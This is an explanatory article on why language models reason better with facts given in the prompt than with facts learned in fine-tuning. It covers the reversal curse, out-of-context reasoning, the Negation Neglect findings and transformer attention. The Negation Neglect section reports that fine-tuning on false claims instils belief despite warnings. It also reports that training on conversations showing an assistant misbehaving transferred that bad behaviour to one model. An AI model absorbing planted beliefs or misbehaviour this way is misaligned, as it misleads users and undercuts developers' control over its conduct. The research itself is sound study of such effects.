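# Why language models reason better with facts in the prompt than with facts learned in training

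## Two ways a language model can get a fact

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a short word, a piece of a longer word or a punctuation mark. The software around the model picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers this way. The facts in those answers come either from the text the model is continuing or from training, the earlier process that set the model's internal numbers.

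A prompted fact is one in the text the model is processing when it answers. A trained fact is one that appeared only in its training data, so the model must recall it without such text. Models can usually reverse, combine and draw conclusions from prompted facts, but they may repeat a trained fact word for word when asked and still fail to use it in an answer that depends on it. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (2022) treated the two as "fundamentally different kinds of information".

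### One invented fact, by both routes

Take the sentence "The architect of the Skerrin Point lighthouse was Edda Vollmer." Neither the lighthouse nor the architect exists, so no model should have the fact already.

Suppose a user types that sentence and then asks who the architect was. The model performs a fixed sequence of calculations, called a forward pass, on the whole text to get a probability for each possible next token. The calculations use a large set of numbers, called weights, which don't change after training ends. "Edda" should be a likely token because the name is in the prompt. The software adds it to the text, and the next pass produces "Vollmer". If the user then asks again in a new conversation without the sentence, the model has no more information about the architect than it had originally.

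A model's context window is the text it can read at any moment. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* compares the window to a working memory, separate from the training data, and counts the model's own response as part of it. So once a model has written a sentence, it can read that sentence just as it reads the prompt.

Now put the Vollmer sentence in a training document instead. Training runs on next-token prediction. The training program gives the model the opening words, "The architect of the Skerrin Point lighthouse was", and looks up the probability that the model assigns to the token that really comes next. If "Edda" gets a probability of 1 in 1,024, the penalty is −log₂(1/1,024), or 10 bits. The program then nudges the weights in whatever direction lowers the penalty, and does the same at every position in every document. For a document of n tokens, the quantity it tries to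 bring down is the average

loss = −(1/n) Σ log P(token i | the tokens before it).

After enough passes the probability of "Edda" might be 1 in 2, and the penalty 1 bit. At no point does anyone enter "Skerrin Point: Vollmer" in a table. The document itself is absent when a user later asks about the lighthouse, and all that remains of it is a slight difference in a great many weights. The prompt holds only the question, and the name has to come out of those weights. (Training also rewarded one direction only, from lighthouse to architect, and a question that starts from Vollmer asks for a reversal, which is where trained facts fail most famously.)

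Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous collection of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set. Most experiments on trained facts use fine-tuning, because teaching an existing model facts about an invented architect costs far less than pretraining a new model.

Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, a preprint, put both routes into one notation. Write D for the new text, Q for the correct answer and θ₀ for the original weights. The prompt route keeps θ₀ and gives the model D to read, so the answer has probability p(Q | D; θ₀). Fine-tuning replaces θ₀ with new weights θ(D) and gives the model nothing extra to read, so the probability is p(Q; θ(D)). Either way, the gain from the new text is

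gain = log₂ [ p(Q) with the new text / p(Q) without it ].

In the lighthouse example, the probability of "Edda" went from 1/1,024 to 1/2, a gain of 9 bits. Chlon and Huang show that the average gain equals the information about the answer in the model's memory (either the processed prompt or the changed weights), plus a "prior repair", minus a "decoding loss". Prior repair is the help that a text can give without containing the answer. For instance, a list of other lighthouses and their architects makes a person's name a more likely continuation. Decoding loss is the gap between the model's actual prediction and the best prediction its memory would allow. The weights can therefore hold information that barely improves the answer. Facts of roughly this sort, which a model states when asked but doesn't use elsewhere, are informally called "floating beliefs".

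### Where the facts are, and where the reasoning is

Naming the architect takes recall but no reasoning. A second invented fact is that Edda Vollmer grew up in Trieste. Asking in which city the architect of the Skerrin Point lighthouse grew up is then a two-hop question, because the answer needs both facts. Vollmer, whom the question never names, connects the two facts and is called the bridge entity. The model can write out its steps before the answer, which is called a chain of thought, or it can give the city at once.

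A model may or may not write out its reasoning steps, whether the facts are in the prompt or in its weights.

| | Steps written out | Steps not written out |
|---|---|---|
| **Facts in the prompt** | The prompt states both facts and asks for the city. The model writes "The architect was Vollmer, and Vollmer grew up in Trieste", then answers. | The prompt states both facts and demands the city alone. The model writes "Trieste". |
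| **Facts in the weights** | The prompt contains only the question. The model writes both facts from memory, then answers. | The prompt contains only the question and demands the city alone. The model writes "Trieste". |

Cases in the lower left cell can change as the model writes out its steps, because a trained fact becomes very like a prompted one once it is written down. After the model writes "The architect was Vollmer", the name is in the context window, and the second step can start from it. Some cases also mix the two sources, as when a user pastes in a contract and asks whether a clause is legal. The user supplies one premise and relies on the model's training for the other.

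People often compare the upper left cell with the lower right one and call it a comparison of prompts with weights. Owain Evans (2023) made this comparison in *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, a talk on AI safety. In one case, the premises "A implies B" and "A" were in the prompt, and the model reasoned step by step to B. In the other, the same premises were in separate training documents, and the model had to answer without any chain of thought. When an audience member asked whether the two changes could be studied separately, Evans agreed that they could. Changing both suited his purpose, since he cared about conclusions that a model might reach with no visible trace. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of a fact's location, because if the model does worse in the second case, either change could be responsible.

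### What "out-of-context" means

Reasoning without visible steps is usually called out-of-context reasoning, though the term's meaning has changed. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, a short primer (Evans, 2026), applies it to any case where a model reaches a conclusion "that requires non-trivial reasoning" and that reasoning "is not present in the context window". Evans gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. If a model told to reply immediately writes "Camilo José Cela", it has presumably used its forward pass to combine the facts that Swift was born in 1989 and that Cela won that year. If the model first writes down the year and the laureate, Evans calls this in-context reasoning, even though both facts come from training.

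The 2026 definition concerns unwritten reasoning steps, so it covers the whole right-hand column of the table, including cases where the prompt supplies everything except the working. Evans gives the example of calculating 28 × (84 − (34 + (99 × 576))) without writing any intermediate steps. He also suggests that in some cases part of the reasoning takes place during training, as the model finds a compact way to represent many separate documents.

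An earlier paper, *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2023), which Evans co-authored, used the term more narrowly to mean the ability to recall facts from training and use them in answering a prompt that does not directly mention them. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on descriptions of imaginary chatbots, including the facts that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. The test prompt asked how Latent AI's chatbot would reply to a question about the weather. It mentioned neither Pangolin nor German, and the model was supposed to reply in German straight away. This usage covers only the lower right cell of the table. More formally, a model reasons out of context when a training document d influences its output on a prompt x and the link between d and x is hard to see. Berglund and colleagues concede that, by this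 definition, nearly all reasoning by language models is out-of-context to some degree, because it all depends on something outside the prompt. Even the sum above depends on arithmetic that the model learned in training.

They borrowed the word from *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023), which described out-of-context *learning*. That paper's training data contained definitions, which linked a meaningless alias such as "xyz" to a historical figure such as Cleopatra, and, in separate documents, questions and answers that used only the alias. A model facing a new question about "xyz" could identify the person only from training data outside the prompt. Krasheninnikov and colleagues wanted to know how far training makes a model "internalize" a statement, that is, treat it as true when answering related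 questions. For example, a model that had internalized "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would direct a tourist who wanted to see the tower to Rome.

Out-of-context learning, in this sense, refers to how a training document affects a model's later answers. Fine-tuning on the Vollmer sentence succeeds as out-of-context learning if the model then treats Vollmer as the architect wherever that is relevant to an answer, with or without written steps. Out-of-context reasoning, in the 2026 sense, means reaching a conclusion without written steps, wherever the premises came from. A fine-tuned model that immediately answers "Trieste" is an example of both. Researchers use these terms loosely, however. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) classifies the chatbot experiments as "out-of-context learning".

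### Learning a fact and learning a task

"In-context learning" also has a narrow and a broad sense. *When Context Sticks* (2026) uses the narrow sense, in which a model picks up a task from a few demonstrations in its prompt. For example, the prompt might give three English words with their French translations, then a fourth word to translate. *Nested Learning* (2025) uses the broad sense, which is a model's ability to adapt to and learn from whatever context it has. The model's weights don't change in either case. Using the Vollmer sentence in a prompt is in-context learning only in the broad sense, because the sentence states a fact and doesn't demonstrate a task.

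Many papers that compare fine-tuning with in-context learning study tasks rather than facts, which can mislead readers of the literature. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models learn an artificial grammar, although its comparison of fine-tuning to a closed-book exam and in-context learning to an open-book one makes it sound like a study of facts. A model gets between 1 and 1,024 sample strings of symbols, through training or in the prompt, with no instructions, and has to learn the pattern well enough to tell new grammatical strings from faulty ones. The strings assert nothing, so there is nothing to reverse or combine with a second fact. A single string also cannot determine the grammar, whereas one sentence is enough to say who built a lighthouse. The method that works better on this task may therefore not work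 better for facts.

Some material falls between a fact and a procedure. *New News* (Park, Zhang and Tanaka, 2025) includes an invented report that mathematicians have defined the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and then asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4 (28). The report states a single fact, but the model has to carry out a procedure to use it.

### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose a model answers the Trieste question correctly when both facts are in the prompt but gets it wrong after fine-tuning on them. A researcher would need to rule out some more ordinary explanations before concluding anything about prompts and weights.

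Real facts are hard to use in this test. Asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", a model may name Yoko Ono because it combined two facts, or because a web page in its pretraining data already linked the song to the spouse. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, note that it is hard to search pretraining data for such pages, so they use fictional characters. Lampinen and colleagues replace ordinary nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words, so that "dogs are mammals" becomes "gruds are abmes". Running the test on the model before it is trained on the new facts then shows whether the answers can be guessed. Park and colleagues prefer invented but plausible news, such as a sprinter named Andres Patel running 100 metres in 9.50 seconds. This is closer to what people want from an updated model, but it also tests whether the model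 favours the new fact over an old one, because Usain Bolt is one of the wrong answer choices.

Both routes must also carry the same information. Lampinen and colleagues do this by joining the training documents end to end and placing them in the prompt. For their largest datasets they use a random eighth of the documents, partly because the documents repeat one another and partly because very long prompts caused interference, so the match is close but not exact. Paraphrases can also make the information unequal. Balesni and colleagues write each question-and-answer pair in 30 versions, and Berglund and colleagues describe each chatbot in 300. If some paraphrases of the Vollmer sentence put the architect first and the prompt contains only the original, the fine-tuned model has seen the fact in an order that the prompt never shows. The two routes also use computation at different times, fine-tuning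 during training and in-context learning at every answer. Ghosh and colleagues note this difference, so they equalize the data rather than the computation and compare each route at its best settings. They criticize some earlier studies for fine-tuning for as little as one pass through the data.

Experiments also need to check recall, because if the fine-tuned model cannot name the architect, its failure on the Trieste question shows only that it did not learn that fact in training. Balesni and colleagues therefore ask about each fact separately before asking the model to combine them. Lampinen and colleagues test rewordings that keep the original direction of each fact. This check is somewhat stricter, since a model could pass a test in the original wording by completing a memorised sentence.

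The scoring method can also distort the comparison. Ghosh and colleagues argue that the raw probability of a correct answer is a poor way to compare the two routes, because both the prompt and the weights differ between them. They instead check whether a model ranks correct strings above near misses. Lampinen and colleagues do something similar for facts, using wrong answers that are true of another entity in the data so that a model can't succeed just by choosing a familiar phrase. Researchers must also treat chain of thought the same way for both routes. Otherwise they are making the diagonal comparison in the table, which mixes the effect of the route with the effect of chain of thought.

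Even with these precautions, fine-tuning on a few thousand synthetic sentences is an imperfect substitute for pretraining on many varied documents, which is how models get most of their facts. Balesni and colleagues warn that the artificial set-up can cause "spurious failures" and that memorised answers can cause spurious successes. A model that cannot use a fine-tuned fact about Edda Vollmer might do better with a fact about Christopher Wren that appeared in thousands of pretraining documents.

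## Comparisons of the same facts given in the prompt and in training

Reversal is the simplest inference to test with facts in the prompt and facts learned in training, because it needs only one fact. A model that can name Edda Vollmer as the architect of the Skerrin Point lighthouse should also be able to name the lighthouse when asked what Vollmer designed. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports that models fine-tuned on facts of this kind couldn't reverse them at all, although models had almost no trouble when the fact was in the prompt.

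### Reversing a single fact

The experiment used invented celebrities, each with a description that fits nobody else. Daphne Barrington, for example, is the director of "A Journey Through Time". Thirty of the facts always put the name first, and thirty always put the description first. Another thirty appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could pick up the pattern that people state facts both ways round. With 30 paraphrases of each fact in each order, the training set came to 3,600 documents. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, on all of them and then asked about the facts in wordings that the training documents had not used. For the largest version of GPT-3, these percentages of answers matched the right one exactly:

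| Order in the training documents | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The most useful comparison is between 96.7% and 0.0%. In both cases the question gave the description and asked for the name, and the only difference was whether the training sentences had put the name last or first. (The 50.0% is lower partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name.)

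A model that scores zero could still have partly learned the facts, so Berglund and colleagues also checked whether it gave the right name a higher probability than a random name from the dataset. They found no statistically significant difference in any of the 12 runs, which covered four model sizes. In one run of the largest model, the average log-probability was −10.47 for the right name and −10.28 for a random one, so the right name was slightly less likely.

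Changing the training settings, enlarging the dataset to 40,000 documents and switching to another model, Llama-7b, also made no difference. Order mattered for instructions too. Some models were trained on instructions that put the question first, such as an instruction to answer a question about a favourite childhood book with "Charlotte's Web". These models gave the required answer to new questions more than 80% of the time. Models trained on instructions that put the answer first did so less than 7% of the time.

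In the prompt version of the test, Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 one celebrity fact and asked for its reversal. GPT-3 scored 100% at every size and in both directions, except that the smallest model scored 96.67% in one direction. This isn't a fair comparison with the fine-tuning result, because the prompt had the one relevant sentence directly above the question, along with three worked demonstrations of a reversal, whereas the fine-tuned model had to find the right fact among 90 and had no demonstrations.

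Berglund and colleagues also looked for the effect in facts from pretraining. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named them 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave it the parent's name from each pair and asked for the child, it succeeded 33% of the time. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The researchers treat this result as tentative because they didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data. OpenAI may also have trained the model to withhold personal information, although Llama-1 models without that training showed the same asymmetry.

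*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines the reversal test in terms of inverse relations. If training states that A stands in relation R to B, the model should be able to get from B to A by the inverse relation, R⁻¹. For example, the inverse of "are a type of" is "include", so a model trained on "dogs are a type of mammal" should be able to infer that "mammals include dogs". The common shorthand "A is B, so B is A" is slightly inaccurate because it would also turn "dogs are mammals" into "mammals are dogs". A model that swapped the nouns this way would be making a different mistake from failing to infer the inverse relation.

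Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that models can reverse a fact only if training required them to predict the entity that comes first in the forward statement.

### The whole dataset in the prompt

Lampinen and colleagues made the comparison fairer by putting all or a large part of the training set in the prompt, so the model had to find the relevant fact among the others. Their main experiments used four datasets and Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024.

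| Dataset | Training documents | Test | Advantage of the prompt over fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented celebrities | 3,600 one-sentence descriptions from the reversal curse experiment | Pick the name that fits a description, from four | Very large |
| Nonsense comparisons | 100 comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each in 10 documents | Choose "less" or "more" for "glon are … dangerous than femp" | Noticeable but smaller |
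| Nonsense syllogisms | 69 documents, each with two premises | Pick the conclusion that follows, from six | Large |
| Nonsense hierarchy | 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects | Pick the true statement among false ones | Moderate overall, minimal for categories with only one stated fact |

A program scored answers the same way whether the facts were in the prompt or learned in training. It attached each candidate answer to the question, without listing the choices in the prompt, and picked the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. The model wrote no chain of thought in either case, so a difference in written reasoning can't explain the results.

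On the celebrity data, the model with the documents in its prompt picked the right name almost every time, while the fine-tuned model was almost never right. Blind guessing among the four names would score 25%, and the model scored about that before any training, so fine-tuning made it much worse than chance. Lampinen and colleagues explain that, whatever the description, the fine-tuned model gave the highest probability to names it had learned to produce during training. These names came from the set of celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders. The names in the test questions had appeared only at the start of a sentence, with no description before them. The near-zero score therefore reflects a bias towards certain names as well as a failure to reverse the facts, and a fairer estimate of the gap would be the difference between near-perfect accuracy and chance.

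The nonsense comparisons avoid this problem, because the two candidate answers are identical except that one has "less" where the other has "more". On these comparisons, putting the facts in the prompt still gave better results than training on them, but by a smaller margin.

Syllogisms require two premises. A training document might state that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon. In the test, the correct conclusion about yomp and troff was "All troff are yomp". Both premises were next to each other in one document, so the fine-tuned model didn't have to connect facts from different places, which a typical two-hop test requires. It scored above chance, but well below the model with the documents in its prompt. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that some of its success came from word association. A model trained on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" may assign a high probability to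 "All X include Z" because the words often appear together. The same association would mislead it if the premises began with "some", because "Some X include Y" and "Some Y include Z" don't establish that any X include Z.

### One item by both routes

The hierarchy is the richest of the four datasets and the closest to ordinary knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues took real categories, each with one to six properties of its own and others inherited from the categories above it. They wrote up the facts in nonsense words, as articles of 4 to 20 sentences in a loosely Wikipedia-like style.

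Suppose one article contains "gruds are a type of abmes" and another contains "abmes are rony". These sentences are "dogs are a type of mammal" and "mammals are warm-blooded" with nonsense words in place of the real ones. The test measures whether the model can infer that gruds are rony.

Fine-tuning makes "abmes" a more likely continuation of "gruds are a type of" and "rony" a more likely continuation of "abmes are". No document contains "gruds are rony", so no training step rewards that sentence directly. At test time, the program gives the model the words "gruds are", without the articles, and compares the probabilities of "rony" and "zept". Both words followed "are" in training, so having seen them there doesn't help the model choose. To infer the correct answer, "rony", the model has to combine two facts stored in its weights without writing either down.

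To test facts given in the prompt, the program puts the articles before the question and compares the same two words. The model still can't write down the step through abmes, but it can read both sentences while it computes its answer.

A reversal from the same articles would start with "abmes include" and ask for "gruds". The fine-tuned model was trained to produce "abmes" after "gruds", not the reverse. When the articles are in the prompt, the original sentence is available to the model whichever word the question starts with.

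Lampinen and colleagues found that models did better on both reversals and syllogisms when the facts were in the prompt than when they were learned through fine-tuning. The prompt also helped somewhat with questions that reworded a training statement but kept its direction. A fine-tuned model that has trouble with rewordings will have some of the same trouble with reversals and syllogisms, so results on those questions don't measure inference alone. But the prompt's advantage was considerably larger on those questions, so weaker recall of the individual facts is unlikely to account for the whole difference.

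Putting the facts in the prompt made little difference for held-out categories, where the training documents gave only the parent category and the model had to infer everything else. If the documents contain only "gruds are a type of abmes" about gruds, the model has to infer every property of gruds from the facts given about abmes. The model struggled with this whether the facts were in the prompt or learned in training. One possible contributor is that, for the largest datasets, the prompt contained only a random eighth of the documents, which could easily miss a fact that appears in only a few of them.

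### What makes the gap smaller

Fine-tuning alone did better than chance on some reversals in the hierarchy, which is unexpected given the original reversal curse experiment. Lampinen and colleagues explain this by the other facts around the reversed one. For example, if a model trained on "birds include eagles" has also read that eagles have wings, it can associate eagles with birds through the wings. This can help it when tested on "eagles are a type of bird", even if it never reverses the original sentence. A model trained on an isolated fact about a fictional film director has no related facts to use in this way. Facts from pretraining usually come with many related ones, so the 0% result for invented celebrities probably overstates how badly a model would do with real knowledge.

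A follow-up tested this more directly. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, used a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and divided the reversals in the hierarchy into those that have another route to the answer and those that don't. They also made the test harder. Instead of scoring a list of candidates, they asked the model to write down every correct answer and gave it an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of its answers that were right) and recall (the share of right answers that it found):

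F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If four categories are correct and the model lists three, of which two are right, its precision is 2/3, its recall is 1/2 and its F1 is about 0.57.

Ordinary fine-tuning did poorly on this test too. Chaudhry and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned model to write a long chain of thought in which it recalled relevant facts before answering. On syllogisms, it then did about as well as a model that had the whole dataset in its prompt. It remained well behind on reversals where there was no other way to reach the answer. Written reasoning therefore makes up for much more of the disadvantage of trained facts when the model can reach the conclusion by a series of forward steps than when it has to recall a fact in reverse.

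The follow-up also dealt with the bias in the celebrity data. During fine-tuning, Chaudhry and colleagues had the model produce random names from the dataset, so that it learned to output every name. The model still did much better with the facts in the prompt. This makes the celebrity result more convincing, but the replication isn't independent, because Arslan Chaudhry and Andrew Lampinen worked on both papers and both papers used Google models.

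The advantage of the prompt also depends on the size of the model. Lampinen and colleagues repeated the hierarchy tests on a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B. It did worse on some tests, including syllogisms, with the documents in its prompt than after fine-tuning. They attributed this to small models being poor at learning from context, as other researchers had found. A small model may be unable to find the fact it needs among thousands of sentences in the prompt.

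The model also scored considerably lower with the documents in its prompt when Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words. This might be why the advantage of having facts in the prompt was smaller for "femp" and "glon" than for Daphne Barrington. Fine-tuning repeats the nonsense words many times, which may make them more familiar to the model than when they appear only in the prompt. If so, the experiments with nonsense words underestimate the gap for facts about ordinary people and things.

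Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one family of models. They think the results will carry over to others, because other researchers have already seen models fail at reversals after fine-tuning and succeed at them when the facts are in the prompt. That is reasonable evidence for reversals, but weaker support for the results on syllogisms and the hierarchy.

### Training on documents that label a claim false

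Facts learned in training have too little effect in reversals and syllogisms. The Negation Neglect study (2026) found a case where training had too much effect in models from several other developers.

The researchers chose six false claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python programming. For each claim, they generated varied documents that treated it as true. They then added several sentences before and after each document warning that the story was fabricated and that nobody should believe it. A person who read one of the Sheeran documents would not believe that he had won the race.

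The main experiment fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large Chinese model, for each claim. There were fifty questions of four types about each claim, and the "belief rate" is the share of answers in which the model treated the claim as true.

| What the model had to go on | Average belief rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 2.5% |
| Training on the documents without warnings | 92.4% |
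| Training on the documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| The documents with warnings, in the prompt | 15.3% |

In training, the warnings lowered the belief rate by less than four percentage points. The same warnings in the prompt led the model to reject the claims in most of its answers. When the researchers placed a warning immediately before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim, the trained model still had a similar belief rate.

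Other ways of correcting the documents worked better. When the text explained what had really happened (Noah Lyles won the race), the belief rate fell to 39.9%. Putting the negation inside the sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", worked best, with belief rates of 0% and 7% for the two claims tested.

The 7% came from the claim that Brennan Holloway, an invented man, works as a dentist. After training on many statements that he is not a dentist, the model denied the claim in open-ended answers but would still write "dentist" when filling a gap in a sentence. Repeating the denial had created an association between the name and the job. When the researchers stopped the training program from rewarding words related to dentistry, the rate dropped to 1.6%.

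Next-token prediction may explain why the position of the negation matters. Training on "Ed Sheeran did not win" teaches the model to produce the denial itself. If the warning is in a separate sentence, the document still contains "Ed Sheeran won", and the model is trained to predict those words. One way to predict them better is to make the claim more likely in every context. The model could instead learn that the claim appears only in documents marked as false, which would fit the training data equally well. It is unclear why training doesn't lead to this result.

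The researchers first trained a smaller Qwen model on the documents with repeated warnings, along with 150 questions whose answers didn't accept the claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015. The model learned to predict the documents and to deny the eruption. Its average loss on unseen documents fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same as without the extra answers. The weights could therefore represent the documents accurately without treating the claim as true. But when the researchers removed the 150 answers and continued training on the documents, the belief rate quickly rose again. They conclude that training has a built-in tendency towards treating such claims as true, and they leave its origin open.

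In an informal trial, the same researchers put a paragraph describing the claim in front of each training document and excluded that paragraph from the loss. The model did not adopt the claim at all, even though it still trained on the full documents. This fits a suggestion by Lampinen and colleagues that a model learns less from a sentence when the text before it makes it easy to predict. In this trial, the added paragraph made the claim easy to predict, which left little for the weights to learn.

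Documents that described a claim as fiction, or gave it a 3% chance of being true, had much the same effect as documents that negated it. With the smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the belief rate rose from 12.0% to over 97% for every qualification the researchers tried. Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also showed negation neglect. In another experiment, the documents contained conversations in which an assistant behaved badly, with a warning that models should not respond in this way. One Qwen model picked up the bad behaviour about as much as it did from the conversations without the warning, although some other models did not.

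Pretraining doesn't produce models that treat Hogwarts as real, even though the Harry Potter novels don't constantly remind readers that they are fiction. This doesn't necessarily mean the effect is limited, because the web is full of pages that discuss Harry Potter as a series of books and films, and those pages may prevent the false belief where a warning label does not. In another informal trial, half the documents asserted a claim and half negated it within the sentence, and belief in the more outlandish claims ended up near zero. The experiments also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged, so whether full fine-tuning or pretraining would give the same results needs to be tested.

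The difference between training and prompting here is not the same as in a reversal. The fine-tuned models readily brought up Sheeran's gold medal across a wide range of questions, but they had lost the information that he never won it. Models that read the same document in the prompt could use that information.

### Studies that find little or no gap

Other researchers have compared the prompt with fine-tuning and found them roughly equal, or found fine-tuning better. Most of this work concerns tasks.

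*Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach et al., 2023) tested the belief that models generalize better from examples in the prompt than from fine-tuning. Much of the earlier evidence came from comparing models of very different sizes, such as GPT-3 with 175 billion weights for prompting and RoBERTa-large with 350 million for fine-tuning. Mosbach and colleagues used the same seven OPT models, from 125 million to 30 billion weights, for both. Each model got 16 examples of a task, either in the prompt or as training data. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

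The harder test used sentence pairs that share their words but not their meaning. "The lawyer thanked the judge" doesn't imply "The judge thanked the lawyer", so a model that only looks for overlapping words will get it wrong. With examples from a dataset called RTE, fine-tuning a model with 13 billion weights worked better than putting examples in its prompt, by about 11 percentage points. At 30 billion weights, the prompt worked better by about 2 points. Results for both methods varied widely with the examples and the wording of the prompt, and Mosbach and colleagues conclude that the two generalize similarly when everything else is equal.

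The formal-language comparison favours fine-tuning more clearly. Ghosh and colleagues presented it in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Its strings are made of blocks of digits. For example, one kind of block is either "6 5" or "6 4 5", another is either "3 1" or "1 2 3", and a third is either "9 8 7" or "8 7". A higher rule sets the orders in which the blocks may appear. Under these rules, "6 5 3 1 8 7" could be part of a valid string, but changing one digit could make the whole string invalid. The near misses in the test were invalid strings that differed from valid ones by one such edit.

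Ghosh and colleagues scored 18 models with up to 13 billion parameters by AUC, here the chance that a model ranks a random valid string above a random invalid one. Guessing gives 0.5. Every fine-tuned model eventually scored above 0.99, usually after a few hundred examples. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, average scores for different model families ranged from 0.59 to 0.78. Fine-tuning usually also gave higher scores when both methods used the same number of examples, although a few models, including Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, did nearly as well with the examples in the prompt.

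Changing the language's symbols while keeping its grammar affected learning from the prompt much more than fine-tuning. Learning from the prompt worked worst with tokens that the model had rarely seen in pretraining. Lampinen and colleagues' result with nonsense names also suggests that learning from the prompt works best when the model is already somewhat familiar with the words.

Ghosh and colleagues then changed between one and five rules of the grammar and tested the models on the resulting languages without giving them any new examples. Fine-tuning no longer had an advantage over in-context learning, and both methods did well on the language with one changed rule and poorly on the others.

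These findings can be reconciled with the experiments on facts. When a model learns a task, the test usually has the same form as the training. The model practises on valid strings and then judges more valid strings, or it practises answering "Yes" and "No" about pairs of sentences and then does so for new pairs. Fine-tuning therefore trains the model to produce the kind of output that the test requires. The same is true when a fact is tested in its original direction, where GPT-3 reached 96.7% on the invented celebrities. A reversal requires an output that the model was never trained to produce. Fine-tuning tends to have the advantage when the test resembles the training examples, and in the formal languages that advantage disappeared when the test differed from them.

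Examples also serve different purposes in the two cases. A model pretrained on a large part of the web has already learned most of what it needs to judge whether one sentence follows from another, so 16 examples mainly show it which judgement to make and how to express it. But it could not have learned from pretraining who directed "A Journey Through Time", so the examples have to supply that fact.

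In a small experiment, Lampinen and colleagues invented "derivatoids", a set of rules for transforming mathematical expressions that resembles calculus. Under these rules, 64ˣ becomes x⁶⁴, and "sin" becomes "meep". With only a few examples, the model did better when they were in the prompt than when it was fine-tuned on them. Adding more examples to the prompt made little difference, while fine-tuning on more examples steadily improved the results. Which method works better for a task can therefore depend on the number of examples.

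Not everyone agrees that fine-tuning and learning from the prompt work equally well, even for learning tasks. *Comparing the learning dynamics of in-context learning and fine-tuning in language models* reports that models fine-tuned on a few examples generalize less well than models that learn from the prompt. It proposes that fine-tuning suppresses features of the input that don't matter for the task, while a model learning from the prompt retains them. A slightly different test might depend on those features.

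Model size could also explain part of the disagreement. The largest models tested had 30 billion weights in Mosbach and colleagues' study and 13 billion in Ghosh and colleagues', and Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B showed how poorly a small model can use what is in its prompt. Ghosh and colleagues doubt that larger models would change their conclusion, because they expect fine-tuning to improve with size too. But their fine-tuned models already score above 0.99, so those scores have almost no room to rise, and the scores with facts in the prompt have much more.

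## How a model reads a fact in the prompt and recalls one from its weights

Almost every large language model is a transformer, a neural network that turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and revises the vectors in a series of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the existing vector, so information builds up at each position. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the last position to calculate the probability of each possible next token.

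Attention carries a fact in the prompt to the position where the model needs it. If the model learned the fact in training, it must first retrieve it from its weights, which in many models happens mainly in the feed-forward networks. Attention then carries the fact to that position.

### Reading a fact in the prompt

An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search term, the key is the label that a search term can match, and the value is the content that the search returns. If q is the query of the current token, the layer gives each position t the weight

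weight(t) = exp(q · k(t) / √d) / Σ exp(q · k(s) / √d),

where d is the length of a key and the sum runs over every position s up to the current one. The layer then adds up the values in proportion to these weights. For all tokens at once, the formula is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M) V.

Softmax turns a row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1, as in the first formula. M is the causal mask, which adds minus infinity to the score of every later position. Those positions get a weight of zero, so no token receives information from the text after it. Suppose the current token can attend to four positions, and one scores 5 while the other three score 0. The position that scores 5 gets exp(5)/(exp(5) + 3), or 98% of the weight, so the output is nearly a copy of its value.

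Copying the next word of a repeated phrase takes two such steps. Suppose the prompt contains "Edda Vollmer" and "Edda" appears again later. In one layer, attention adds to each token's vector a record of the token before it, so the vector at "Vollmer" now includes "preceded by Edda". In a later layer, the query at the second "Edda" matches that record, and the value attention returns makes "Vollmer" the likely next token. Researchers call the component that does the second step an induction head. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) reports that accuracy fell in longer sequences when the transformer encoded each token's absolute position, but stayed stable when it encoded the distances between tokens.

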